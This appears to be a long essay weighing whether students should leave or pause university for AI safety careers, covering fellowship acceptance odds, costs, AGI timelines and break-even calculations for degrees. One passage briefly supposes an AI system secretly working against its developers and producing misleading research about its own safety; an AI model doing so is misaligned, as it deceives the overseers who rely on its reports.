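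Beard thinks driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety work within three months. Nearly all the people he advised who found such work had followed steps like these, but we can't tell from that how many others followed the same steps and found nothing. Three months is a reasonable time to prepare a serious application, but a very optimistic forecast of when a school-leaver will start earning.

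### The chance of getting a fellowship

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS. About 120 (5.5%) received offers, and another 63 went on a waiting list. In summer 2022, the first round with open applications, MATS accepted 33% of applicants, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage.

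Pivotal, another research fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. It grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, but a commenter on *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guessed that acceptance rates across the field had stayed about the same because applicant numbers had also grown.

Someone who applies in six rounds, with a 5.5% chance of an offer each time, has a 71% chance (0.945⁶) of six rejections and so a 29% chance of at least one offer. This assumes that each decision is independent of the others.

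In practice, programmes' decisions aren't independent, because they all see the same CV, the same projects and often the same referees. If one programme turns someone down for weak coding, the next is likely to do so too. Suppose that one applicant in five is strong and has a 23.5% chance in each round, while the others have a 1% chance (invented figures). The average chance is still 5.5%.

| Rounds | At least one offer, if everyone has a 5.5% chance | At least one offer, averaged over the mixed group |
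|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 13.4% |
| 6 | 28.8% | 20.7% |

The average chance of at least one offer in six rounds falls from 29% to 21%, but the chance is 80% for a strong applicant and about 6% for everyone else. Rejections are also evidence of which group an applicant is in. After three rejections, the average chance of an offer in the next round drops from 5.5% to 3.3%.

People who reapply to MATS do better than this example suggests. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that in summer 2026, mentors listed 15.2% of returning applicants as people they wanted, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some returning applicants had probably improved since their last attempt, others had come close before, and weaker applicants may have given up, so the gap can't show how much reapplying would help any particular person. It does suggest that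 spending a few months on a better project helps more than sending the same application to another programme.

Luck also plays a part. *MATS fellow selection* found that applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive rounds. A standard coding test helped predict who got in but not who did well afterwards. These comparisons cover only people who were selected, so they provide little information about the weakest applicants. Still, one or two rejections are poor evidence that someone would be bad at the work.

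An 18-year-old should probably start by assuming their chance is below 5.5%, since many other applicants have years of study or work behind them. Published code or research could raise that chance considerably.

### What it costs to try

Applications take longer than most people expect. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, including 13 hours on applications to particular mentors. If every attempt took that long and had a 5.5% chance of success, applicants would spend an average of 400 hours per offer, or ten weeks of full-time work. The real average is lower because many people leave the process early and applicants can reuse some answers elsewhere.

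Waiting for a place can cost an applicant thousands of euros. For the winter 2027 round, MATS closed applications on 6 September, sends offers in November and starts the programme on 19 January. Someone who prepared for three months before the deadline and got in on the first attempt would wait more than seven months for any pay. If living costs were €1,000 a month (a made-up figure), they would need about €7,500. MATS runs three rounds a year, so someone who got in on the third attempt would wait about eight months longer and need another €8,000.

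People can avoid most of this cost by preparing in the evenings while they study or work. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is by someone who applied to every open fellowship and was rejected by several before MATS accepted them. They sensibly waited for that acceptance before resigning, giving up their flat in South Africa and leaving the country.

Fellows also need money for the months after the programme, when they may not have a job yet. A MATS fellow with free housing and food should be able to save much of the stipend for this.

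### A career in a small field

The skills used in AI safety work vary a lot in how useful they are elsewhere. Programmers, security specialists and accountants have many possible employers, and someone who has worked in government can usually move to another area of policy. Far fewer employers value knowledge of which AI safety charities exist and what their founders disagree about. 80,000 Hours says that many jobs in the field are either well paid or prepare people for well-paid alternatives. This is more plausible for machine-learning engineers than for people who organise reading groups.

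Contacts are useful partly because the field is so small, but its size also makes it fragile. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, probably supplies more than half of the charitable money for AI safety. If it changed its priorities, a worker's employer and several other potential employers could lose funding at the same time. Governments and AI companies also employ safety staff, so the whole field doesn't depend on one donor. A newcomer at a small charity can ask how many months of funding it has and from how many funders.

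Funding for AI safety could also become scarce if AI progress stalls, because donors may lose interest and some own shares in AI companies, which could lose value. People in the field would then need ordinary careers for decades, just as safety jobs became harder to find. This is a strong reason to choose a role that builds skills other employers want.

80,000 Hours warns that facing existential stakes every day can be overwhelming, and that many people will think the work of anyone who becomes prominent is deeply wrong. Todd says he feels less stressed when he believes he is doing his part. Someone who already loses sleep over AI forecasts can't know in advance whether the work would make them more or less stressed, but a part-time course is a way to find out without committing to a job. Friends who work on something else may also help, especially because colleagues, housemates and funders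 in the field often know one another.

### If AI takes over safety research

Technical safety research needs many of the same skills as other AI research, so the forecasts for automated AI research apply to it too. If the fastest forecast, the November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, is right, someone who starts preparing now might finish a first fellowship only months before AI can do most of what they have learned. Naam's data on real research tasks suggest they would have longer.

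AI can already write code, run an experiment and check the result against a known answer. It should be harder to automate deciding which experiment would reveal a hidden danger, or noticing that a convincing result is wrong. Safety researchers also have a reason to keep people involved, because an AI system secretly working against its developers could produce misleading research about its own safety. Labs could use different models to check one another, but those models might share the same faults.

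This probably protects experienced researchers better than beginners. Junior staff often do the coding and routine experiments, and recent AI progress has already shifted demand towards senior people. Todd points out that engineers who review AI-written code have become busier and more valuable. A beginner can't review code well without first learning to write it, and may find fewer paid opportunities to learn.

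80,000 Hours is more hopeful. It expects people in the field to gain much more influence as AI improves, because each of them could direct hundreds of digital workers. A newcomer's judgement and choice of problems would then matter more than their programming speed. But if each person can do that much, an organisation may also decide it needs fewer people.

Policy, operations and communications jobs may last longer where they depend on personal trust, legal authority or meetings with officials. But their routine parts are no safer from automation than other office work. In summer 2026, for example, MATS used language models to screen and score applications, work that programme staff might otherwise have done.

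If junior research jobs disappeared early, that would matter most to someone who wants a secure living, but someone who mainly wants to reduce the risk from AI would welcome AI that did trustworthy safety research better than they could.

### Whether to work for a leading AI company

People who share concerns about the danger of AI disagree strongly about whether to work for the companies that build it. According to 80,000 Hours, some think people should avoid these companies completely, some want worried people to work at even the most reckless ones, and some think it helps to strengthen the most responsible one.

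Supporters of working at AI companies argue that these companies control the technology, so their staff can influence decisions that outsiders only hear about later. Employees can study unreleased models, use far more computing power than most charities can afford, and learn from some of the best researchers. If every worried person refused to apply, people who cared less about safety would fill the jobs. High salaries also let employees save money or donate to independent organisations.

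Critics argue that safety research often makes AI more useful and easier to sell, which helps its developer build the next model sooner. A respected safety team can also make a company look more responsible than it is. Employees may hesitate to criticise an employer that pays them in shares, and managers can ignore their advice when a competitor is about to release something better.

One project from Anthropic's fellowship shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. A fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the protections it uses when releasing more capable models. A supporter could argue that the work made dangerous misuse harder, a critic that it helped Anthropic release those models, and both could be right. The overall effect depends on whether Anthropic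 would otherwise have delayed the release or released the models with weaker protections.

The argument for taking a job so that someone less careful doesn't get it is also weak when the other candidate is almost as good and equally worried about safety. In that case, joining does little harm but also little good. The argument is most convincing for roles where few applicants care about safety, but those roles are often outside the safety team, where the work is more likely to speed up AI development.

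Training is a better reason for a newcomer to join an AI company than influence over its decisions, because junior employees rarely have much influence. For someone who joins to learn, the details of the job matter more than the company's reputation: whether the work mainly makes models safer or more capable, whether the employee can publish it, and what they may say after leaving. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, so outsiders can at least use and criticise much of it.

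A newcomer who thinks AI companies are making a catastrophe more likely can avoid them and still work on safety, though with fewer options and usually for less money. MATS and Astra both offer mentors from independent organisations as well as from AI companies, and governments and charities hire former fellows.

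## Reducing risk now or building skills first

Someone who wants to lower the risk from AI for everyone has to decide when to start as well as where to work. An 18-year-old could apply for fellowships this month, or spend four years at university first and apply with more to offer, though by then it may be too late to help.

A higher yearly chance of catastrophe makes training less worthwhile for a student thinking about their own earnings, because it leaves fewer expected years of extra pay. But it gives an altruist more reason to work on reducing the risk. If a career removes one hundred-thousandth of the risk, it lowers a 10% risk by one in a million and a 50% risk by five in a million, so it does five times as much good in the more dangerous world.

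The value of one person's safety work depends on how much likelier a catastrophe would be without them. A higher risk makes that work proportionally more valuable only if one person can remove the same share of a large risk as of a small one. But someone may put the risk at 95% because they think nobody has any idea how to control advanced AI, in which case one more researcher might change nothing.

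The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, it could expect to survive four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add five years. If the risk were 50%, humanity could expect to survive one more century, and the same cut would add two years. This argument is much weaker if the danger is concentrated around the arrival of advanced AI and falls afterwards, as many people with short timelines believe. It also matters little to anyone who mainly wants to protect people alive today.

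An extra person usually adds more to a small field than to a large one. 80,000 Hours says a newcomer could still be one of fewer than 10,000 people working full-time on the risks. If every doubling of the workforce achieves about the same amount, a newcomer contributes ten times as much in a field of 1,000 as in one of 10,000.

### Todd's scenarios and the length of the window

In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd described three scenarios. If people at the leading AI companies are right, AI will be able to do AI research by itself within a couple of years, and AGI could follow between 2028 and 2030. If they have underestimated obstacles such as limited computing power, automated AI research will arrive in the early 2030s. In the slowest scenario, further scaling becomes too expensive and progress stalls, potentially for decades. The more time there is before transformative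 AI, the more worthwhile it is to build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that improve a person's later options.

In his written guide for 80,000 Hours, Todd says AGI might come in three to five years and that unusually good opportunities to help would probably continue for another one to ten years afterward, while people deploy it, for a total window of roughly 4 to 15 years. He expects the most important moments to come when someone first deploys systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures. He also wants people to be prepared for useful work after 2040 in case AGI doesn't arrive.

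The lower end of this window looks optimistic if the fastest forecasts are right. If humanity lost control of AI within a year, as Lifland fears, people would have almost no time to use new skills. Todd's guide is also based on what AI could do at the end of 2024, so part of the window may already have passed.

He suggests that people under 24 should typically focus more on building career capital, people over 30 should focus more on using the skills they have, and those aged 25 to 30 could do either. A young person's abilities can grow quickly, while someone who has had a long career has less to gain from another year of preparation. Age is only a rough guide, since a 20-year-old who has already published good safety research may have more reason to start work than a 32-year-old who is changing profession.

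Todd's age rule doesn't imply that a school-leaver should go to university. His examples of building career capital include finishing college, taking a master's in machine learning and starting an entry-level policy job. He thinks a job at a relevant organisation is often the best way both to learn and to help. He almost wishes he had moved into AI in 2015 or 2016, because many people who did are now senior in the field.

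A less direct route can work too. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, and later led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd tells her story to show that people can become interested in work that didn't attract them at first. But her route took years, and a student starting now may have less time.

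### When training pays for itself

According to Todd, spending a year to become 30% more productive or influential is probably a good deal. To test this, suppose that a person's work matters for N years, that every year counts equally, and that training takes S of those years. Someone who starts at once contributes N years of work. Someone who trains first contributes N − S years, each worth m times as much. Training is better when:

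m > N / (N − S)

If one year of training multiplies later output by m = 1.3, the window must be longer than about 4.3 years for the training to increase total output. The table shows the value of m needed to break even.

| Length of training | 4-year window | 6-year window | 10-year window | 15-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 3 years | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
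| 4 years | Never pays | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.36 |

Todd's claim holds across almost all of his window. With four years left, a person who trains first loses the equivalent of only a tenth of a year's work, and with 15 years left they gain more than three years' work. But he measures the 30% against what the person would otherwise have done. A beginner who becomes 30% better during a year of study might have improved just as much during a year in a job, in which case the study has gained them nothing.

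A four-year degree is much riskier. To make up for the lost time, it must raise yearly output by two-thirds if the window is ten years, and triple it if the window is six. These figures assume that the alternative is four years of useful safety work, which few school-leavers can get. If they would need two years of preparation anyway, the degree only has to raise their yearly output by a third over a ten-year window, or double it over six. University looks worst for someone who already has an offer to do safety work.

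### When some years matter more than others

Training first sacrifices less impact if the last years of the window matter most. If the window is six years and every year counts equally, a four-year degree has to triple a person's yearly output to make up for the years spent studying. If each of the last two years counts three times as much as each of the first four, the degree has to multiply output by only 1.67. If the first two years count triple instead, it has to multiply output by 5.

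In policy work, people may have most of their influence in a few short periods, as many pandemic specialists did in spring 2020. Suppose one decisive year is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ten-year window. A student on a four-year degree has a 40% chance of missing it, so the degree must multiply their influence by 1.67 to make up for this, as it did when every year counted equally. Bursts of influence are therefore a reason to start early only if they are likely to come soon. They also favour people who can respond at short notice. Some questions in AI policy are so new that a newcomer can read most of the work on them in a few months, so a narrow specialism may prepare a person for such a moment better than a long general course.

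Early work can also make later work more productive. Suppose people become 10% more productive with each year they spend in the field. To match the total output over ten years of someone who started at once, a graduate who spent the first four years on a degree would need to begin work about 2.1 times as productive as an untrained beginner.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares reasons to work earlier and later. The main reason to wait is nearsightedness, his term for how poorly people see distant threats. They may spend years on the wrong danger, or on a problem somebody else would have solved anyway. He thought research on specific risks in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

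Other kinds of work are more valuable early. The sooner people learn that a movement is heading in the wrong direction, the more it helps. Early education, which Ord calls self-improvement, gives a person more years to use what they learned. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for lost time. Ord was least certain how much this last reason mattered.

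Ord recommended movement-building and general skills for the following decade, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. The median expert forecast for roughly human-level AI was then 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Many forecasts are now much earlier, which by his reasoning makes direct research more valuable relative to preparation. A degree started in 2027 also leaves less time to use its skills than one started in 2014. Money and political influence remain useful for longer, because people can redirect them to whatever turns out to matter.

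A student can do some of this early work without leaving university. Running an AI safety group might bring several capable people into the field, and together they could achieve more than the organiser could alone. As a graduate student, Ord had the idea for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. He and Will MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined, though very few student projects grow like that.

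### Whether to act as if AGI will come soon

Some people think everyone should plan for the shortest plausible timeline, even if a longer one is more likely. Todd explains the argument for this in his 80,000 Hours interview: if AGI comes soon, the world will be less prepared and fewer people will have worked on the risks, so each person can make more difference. Someone who is wrong about the date can usually find other useful work later.

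The field's growth makes this a serious argument. If its staff kept growing by around 40% a year for ten years, and each doubling of staff produced the same amount of progress, the value of a given contribution would fall by more than a quarter every year. A four-year degree would then need to make a student about 4.3 times as productive to make up for the delay. Todd's year of training for a 30% gain would never be worthwhile, however long the window was, because it would need to produce a gain of at least 40%.

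But Todd also argues that a student's ability may grow much faster than the value of early work declines. Someone who spends ten years rising to an influential government position might be 10 or even 100 times better placed to help than a new graduate. Even if a student who prepared could contribute nothing should AGI come soon, becoming ten times as effective would make preparation the better choice unless the chance of early AGI was above 90%. If work in the early scenario counted three times as much, the threshold would be 75%.

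These thresholds are too high for a typical student, because few people reach such influential positions. If, for illustration, one person in 20 becomes 50 times more effective and the rest become twice as effective, the average is 4.4 times. The thresholds then fall to 77% and 53%, so people with the fastest forecasts have a good reason to start at once.

Todd's compromise is to aim for a date slightly later than the short scenario. The best year to aim for is the one where a person's ability multiplied by the value of AI work is highest. Todd describes it as the year when rising ability crosses the falling value of the work, but the two have different units, so where they cross depends on how each is scaled. If the value falls by a third each year, waiting helps only while ability grows by more than half each year. A beginner might manage that for a year or two, but hardly anyone could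 keep it up for ten.

*Timelines to what* uses similar reasoning to test whether a master's degree is worthwhile. A student who would be 40% more effective each year with the degree may still reduce risk more without it, because work matters more if transformative AI comes early. The example weights work three times as heavily if transformative AI arrives before 2029 as if it arrives in 2029–36, and a third as heavily if it arrives after 2036. These weights come from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey at Coefficient Giving and, according to the post, may be completely wrong.

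The next table applies those weights to a four-year degree in each of Todd's three scenarios, using invented windows of 4, 10 and 30 years. It shows how much the degree must multiply later output to break even.

| Probability of short, medium and long scenarios | Every year counts equally | Short scenario counts triple, long scenario a third |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

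With equal weights, a degree can be worthwhile even for someone who thinks there is a 70% chance it will come too late. The neglectedness weights change the answer more than the forecasts do, though there is less evidence for them. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the usual case for triple weighting is incomplete because it leaves out how good the future would be if humanity avoided disaster. A society with longer to prepare might make better use of powerful AI, so preventing a catastrophe there would be worth more. That could offset some of the advantage of working on a neglected early scenario.

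### Spreading people across timelines

Ord now thinks nobody should plan around one date. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He sees only about a one-in-five chance of it coming within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

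For a student who puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 80%, the same project would keep only 20% of its value, so it would have to be five times as good as an immediate alternative to match it. Ord's calculation for the book leaves out that work done now is more neglected, which he says can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

Ord repeated the argument in an interview recorded in July, before METR's November report on Anthropic. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises him as saying that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that this wouldn't matter much if it could have 10 to 100 times the impact. People also dread regretting years of effort if AI makes it useless, but Ord thinks such a project can still have been the right choice given what they knew when they started.

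His solution is for different people to prepare for different dates. Each person can specialise, provided that somebody is working on every plausible timeline. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and in key government roles should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast. The staff can influence decisions now, while the students have little influence yet.

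This is good advice for a community, but a student can't easily tell which timelines others are neglecting. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk already give too much weight to very short timelines, though he admits he doesn't know the full range of their work. If every student went to university in response, the field could lose its most capable young recruits just when it needed them. Someone with a rare chance to do good work now should probably take it. The advice to prepare for later suits the many students without such a chance.

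### Choosing the job that fits best

A poor fit can easily reduce what someone achieves more than bad timing does. In his guide for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimates that people can achieve at least ten times more in a path that really suits them. He also thinks it is probably better to do outstandingly well at something for two years than to be mediocre at something directly related to AI for four. The tenfold figure is a judgement, and he gives no data for it there. But even a threefold difference would match the gain a four-year degree needs to break even over a six-year window.

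A student who loves biology and finds programming tedious might do more good by preparing for work on engineered pandemics than by becoming a mediocre AI researcher. In his interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd says that AI could make pandemic risks worse and that reducing them mainly requires skills in engineering and building companies. People also find it easier to keep going for years in work that suits them, which matters if transformative AI turns out to be many years away.

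Few 18-year-olds know what suits them. Todd suggests that people list possible roles for the next two to five years, sort them roughly by impact, run small tests, then try one for 3 to 12 months before reassessing. A university student can test several subjects and types of work in a year, while someone who leaves to pursue one role risks more if it turns out not to suit them.

### When a newcomer adds little or does harm

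The calculations so far assume that working on AI risk helps. Todd admits in his guide for 80,000 Hours that it is extremely hard to know whether a particular piece of work makes things better or worse. Ord worries in *Broad Timelines* that people who announce an early date for transformative AI will discredit the field if it hasn't arrived by then. Wiblin says that a ban on the most advanced AI, which Ord supports, could backfire by leaving many developers just below the limit and ready to race when the ban ends.

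Greater productivity increases the harm a newcomer might do as well as the good. Suppose a newcomer has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, so their expected contribution is 0.2 units. Becoming 30% more productive raises it to 0.26. Better judgement that changes the odds to 70% and 30% would instead double it from 0.2 to 0.4. For someone who might do harm, a year spent learning from critics and experienced colleagues could be worth more than the 30% test suggests.

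A newcomer may also add almost nothing if someone nearly as good would otherwise have taken the job. Experienced managers and project leaders are much harder to replace, so someone who spends several years gaining those skills may make a much bigger difference than they would have as a junior employee. However, they would also run a greater risk that transformative AI arrives before they can use those skills.

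The chance of causing harm isn't a good reason to do nothing, because a beginner can choose work where mistakes do little damage. Repeating a published experiment under a mentor is unlikely to hurt anyone and may reveal an error in the original. Launching a national campaign or publishing a way to bypass a model's safeguards needs much more care.

### Helping from another career

People who choose a different career can still donate. In his interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd said METR had told him it had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. More money would let it hire people and buy computing power. Todd cites METR as evidence that money can help with AI risk, though he doesn't consider it the best place to donate.

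An American electrician on the median wage who gave away 10% would donate about $6,300 a year. If a junior safety post cost $100,000 a year, that would fund about 6% of it. Someone with a 10% chance of getting such a post, who would do it 20% better than the next candidate, has an expected contribution of only 2% of a post. Someone with a weak application could therefore do more good by donating than by pursuing direct work. This comparison overstates the case for donating where organisations have funding but can't find suitable staff, and Todd thinks people who can change careers usually have a larger effect by doing so.

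Apprentices can't give nearly as much, and any money they donate to reduce AI risk is money they won't have if automation ends their careers early. They could save during the apprenticeship and start donating once they qualify, but a donation five years from now may come too late.

Volunteering is a smaller commitment. Todd thinks anyone can help by explaining what is happening with AI, correcting common misconceptions, or building political support for a pause of a year or two if AI begins to speed up its own development. A union electrician who has worked on data centres might persuade a local politician who would ignore a student. Work on data centres also helps AI companies expand, but any one worker's effect is tiny, and a tradesperson who objects to helping them can look for other building work.

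## Leaving, pausing or finishing a course already begun

A student partway through a degree can't get back the years already spent, whether they leave or stay. The decision depends on how long the rest of the course will take, what the diploma will add, and what the student would do instead.

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, drawing on a 2025 Forbes report, that she became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and did not plan to go back. Forbes also reported that Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their developers.

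The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years. If he is right, Blair will have no degree but several years of paid experience, and will be much better off than someone who left to enjoy the time remaining.

Few students have followed them. Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard graduate who was active in the university's AI safety group, counted about ten students in Boston who had dropped out or taken leave over three years because of AGI. He thought more than 100 students there were considering AI safety careers, so leaving was unusual even among people who took the danger seriously. He expected many more to leave in the next few years.

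Blair and Kaufman are poor evidence of what happens to the average leaver, because reporters can find people at well-known organisations much more easily than people who left and found nothing. In an older online discussion, one former student who dropped out without a plan estimated that it took him about a decade longer to become really good at software engineering as a result. Another left after the first year to join a start-up and was glad he did. About two years later he realised that AI safety work would need more formal training, so he transferred to a different university, which suited him better.

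Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, left MIT twice. In summer 2026 he told young founders that his sense of urgency had been "a bit unnecessary" and that people who enjoy college lose nothing by finishing (Fortune, 2026). He was talking about starting companies, and he became a billionaire without the degree, so his remark is weak evidence about what someone who expects AGI in two years should do.

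### A degree arranged around AI safety work

Jurkovic stayed at Harvard and changed how he studied. When he started there, his median estimate was that AGI was 20 years away. By his final year he had lowered it to three years, and after graduating he raised it to five.

He reasoned that a hard course is worth taking when its benefits are spread over 40 years, but that in a career of less than ten years it uses up whole percentage points of the time left for useful thinking. Suppose a course takes 12 hours a week for 14 weeks, or 168 hours, and a year of work has 2,000 hours. The course then takes 2.1% of a four-year career, 0.8% of a ten-year career and 0.2% of a 40-year one, so his claim holds only for very short careers. Even with four years left, the course would be worth taking if it made the person 3% better at everything they did afterwards.

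Jurkovic avoided time-consuming courses such as operating systems and theoretical statistics, but still took linear algebra and introductory statistics. He used the time he saved for research supervised by graduate students, part-time AI safety jobs and organising other students. He also ruled out majors in computer science and statistics because both had slow compulsory courses that seemed irrelevant to his work. Harvard let him design his own major, which he thinks freed hundreds of hours.

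Even 500 hours is only about three months of full-time work. That saved him much less time than leaving two years early would have, but he still earned the diploma. He now thinks he went slightly too far, because his current work sometimes needs more advanced statistics than he learned. A first-year student who drops every course without an obvious use could easily make a bigger mistake, since they know less about the work they will do.

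He would probably have left by his third year if he had been American. As an international student, he needed the degree to stay in the United States, so he counted passing dull required classes as part of his plan.

Staying was also more valuable to him because he and his friends worked on AI safety together and pushed one another to apply for jobs. He considers a short message telling a friend to apply to MATS one of the most useful things he has done. Blair had hoped to find people like that at MIT and was apparently disappointed, according to Landymore. Two students with the same forecast at neighbouring universities could reasonably make different choices because only one of them had found such friends.

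A Canadian who replied to Jurkovic's account had just finished a computer science degree and wondered whether the time would have been better spent on AI safety. He had found much of the mathematics valuable, and the computer science less so. He had not found work after finishing, and was living on savings while he applied for fellowships.

### "Drop out to do what?"

Friends often asked Jurkovic whether they should drop out of university, and he replied, "Drop out to do what?" If they had a full-time AI safety job, he told them to leave. If they planned to study alone and look for work, he hesitated. He thinks university is a good place to wait, because students can learn and keep applying without leaving a gap in their CV. They can then leave once they have a job or a place at MATS or Astra. Since the top fellowships reject around 95% of applicants, many people will have to wait through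 several application rounds.

This is good advice for a student who pays low tuition and has free evenings. It is weaker for one who pays $40,000 a year and has so much coursework that their applications suffer.

Someone replying to *Dropping out isn't a plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few students can choose between staying and a particular employer. The alternative to staying is usually to work out what to do with their lives, which may involve a lot of reading and trial periods at several organisations. The reply's writer thinks students who consider only plans they have already mapped out lose most of the benefit of leaving, because university is so structured that they have never had to direct themselves.

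In another reply, a writer supports leaving for an organisation that wants to hire the student, but thinks many students should stay if nobody would hire them yet and they don't particularly dislike studying. This applies especially to those who need a US visa or want an academic career. The first writer is right that some people can't think clearly about their future with problem sets due every week. But a summer or one semester of leave would give most of them time to think, and they could still come back.

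*Arguments for and against me dropping out* describes a student in Atlanta who was leaving university gradually. It measures effort at university on a scale from 0% for someone who has left to 100% for someone working as hard as they can. The student put in about 65% in the first semester and 40% in the second, while spending more and more time on AI safety, and planned to take one class the next semester, or about 15%. Someone who would otherwise put in so little effort gains only a little extra time by leaving completely, though they could also move to Berkeley or Washington, where most of the field works.

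Taking fewer courses works for a few months but not as a way to get a degree. A student who takes one course a semester instead of five would need 15 years to finish the remaining three years of coursework. One commenter's better suggestion was to switch to a major that needs only about 15 hours a week and graduate on time. The student's arguments for staying included immaturity and the worry that someone with one year of easy courses might not understand a very hard problem well enough to help.

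Students in Atlanta can also look for a job before they leave their course. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group, says it placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26, an unusually good year.

### How the years remaining change the calculation

Finishing becomes a better investment with each year completed, because the remaining cost falls while the diploma's value stays much the same. The break-even formula from the section on valuing training still works if S is the number of years left. The next table assumes that the whole premium comes with the diploma, no fees remain, and the discount rate is 3%.

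Its last two columns show how likely early automation would have to be before finishing the course no longer paid off. They use the example from that section, in which automation either ends the premium after three years or never comes.

| Years left | Premium required at a 10% yearly hazard | Premium required at a 20% yearly hazard | Break-even chance of early automation if the diploma adds 25% | Break-even chance if it adds 50% |
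|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 26% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 30% | 58% | 67% | 86% |
| 3 | 48% | 99% | 46% | 73% |
| 4 | 68% | 151% | 33% | 70% |

Finishing can be worthwhile for a student with one year left, even if they are almost certain that automation will arrive in three years, provided the diploma raises their pay by 50%. They would lose a year's wages, then recover nearly all of them in the two years before automation. On the same timeline, automation would arrive before a student with four years left could graduate. Fees equal to 40% of untrained pay raise the pay premium needed to justify finishing by 40% in every case, so at the lower hazard a student with one year left would need a premium of 19% instead of 14%.

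Much of the premium appears to depend on finishing. In the US, the premium is 66% for graduates and about 10% for people who left without a degree, so graduates earn about 51% more than leavers (1.66 / 1.10 = 1.51). The economists David Jaeger and Marianne Page estimated in 1996 that the diploma itself, rather than the years of study, accounted for more than half of the extra pay from four years of college.

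Leavers are also more likely than graduates to have had poor grades, money trouble or bad health, all of which can reduce later earnings. If half of the 51% gap came from such differences (an invented share), finishing would add about 25%. At a 10% hazard, that is still enough to justify finishing with one year left, but not with two.

Ben Ost, Weixiang Pan and Douglas Webber (2018) avoid much of this problem by comparing students at public universities in Ohio who were narrowly dismissed for low grades with students who narrowly kept their places. The dismissed students earned more at first, but within eight years those who stayed had recovered the cost of staying. That is a long time for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years. But these were weak students, many with several years left, so a good student in their final year should recover the cost much sooner.

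Money matters less to someone who mainly wants to lower the risk for everyone. If they have four years in which to contribute, and finishing their course would take one of them, it must make their later work a third more productive to make up for the delay. Few final years do that, so such a student has a good reason to leave for a strong offer, unless the employer will wait until they graduate. In late 2026, Jurkovic urged researchers to treat any project lasting several months as probably one of their last before AI takes over that kind of work.

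### Pausing instead of leaving

Taking a year off before the final year costs surprisingly little. If the diploma raises pay by 50% and automation never comes, a student who works in an ordinary untrained job during the break loses the equivalent of five to six months of that job's pay, because they work one year at the lower salary instead of the higher one. Someone who spends the year in a well-paid fellowship could earn more overall than if they had not taken the break.

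The bigger danger is that the student never returns. About 37 million working-age Americans have some college but no qualification, and fewer than 3% of them enrol again in a given year, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center. Most have been away a long time and never arranged formal leave, so the figure overstates the risk for a student with a reserved place.

Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, left Stanford in 2005 and has played down the decision because he could have gone back. Not every student who leaves can count on being able to return.

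| University | Usual limit on leave | Coming back |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Two years in total | Undergraduates on approved leave and in good standing return without applying for admission again |
| Georgia Tech | No long guaranteed absence | Undergraduates away for two or more consecutive terms must apply for readmission |
| Technical University of Munich | Normally two semesters, for an important reason such as illness or an internship | Students stay enrolled and register for the next semester |

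A ten-week fellowship could fit into any of these, and a summer one might need no leave at all. But a MATS fellow who accepted a full year's extension would exceed Munich's usual limit. An ordinary job may not count there as an important reason for leave. Universities change these rules and make exceptions, so students need the terms of their own leave in writing.

Funding rules can be stricter than the university's own rules. American students who drop below half-time usually have six months before they must start repaying federal loans. If they withdraw before about 60% of the term has passed, the university may have to return part of their aid and bill them for it. In Germany, students receive no BAföG (state support for students from poorer families) during a semester of leave. A private scholarship may end altogether.

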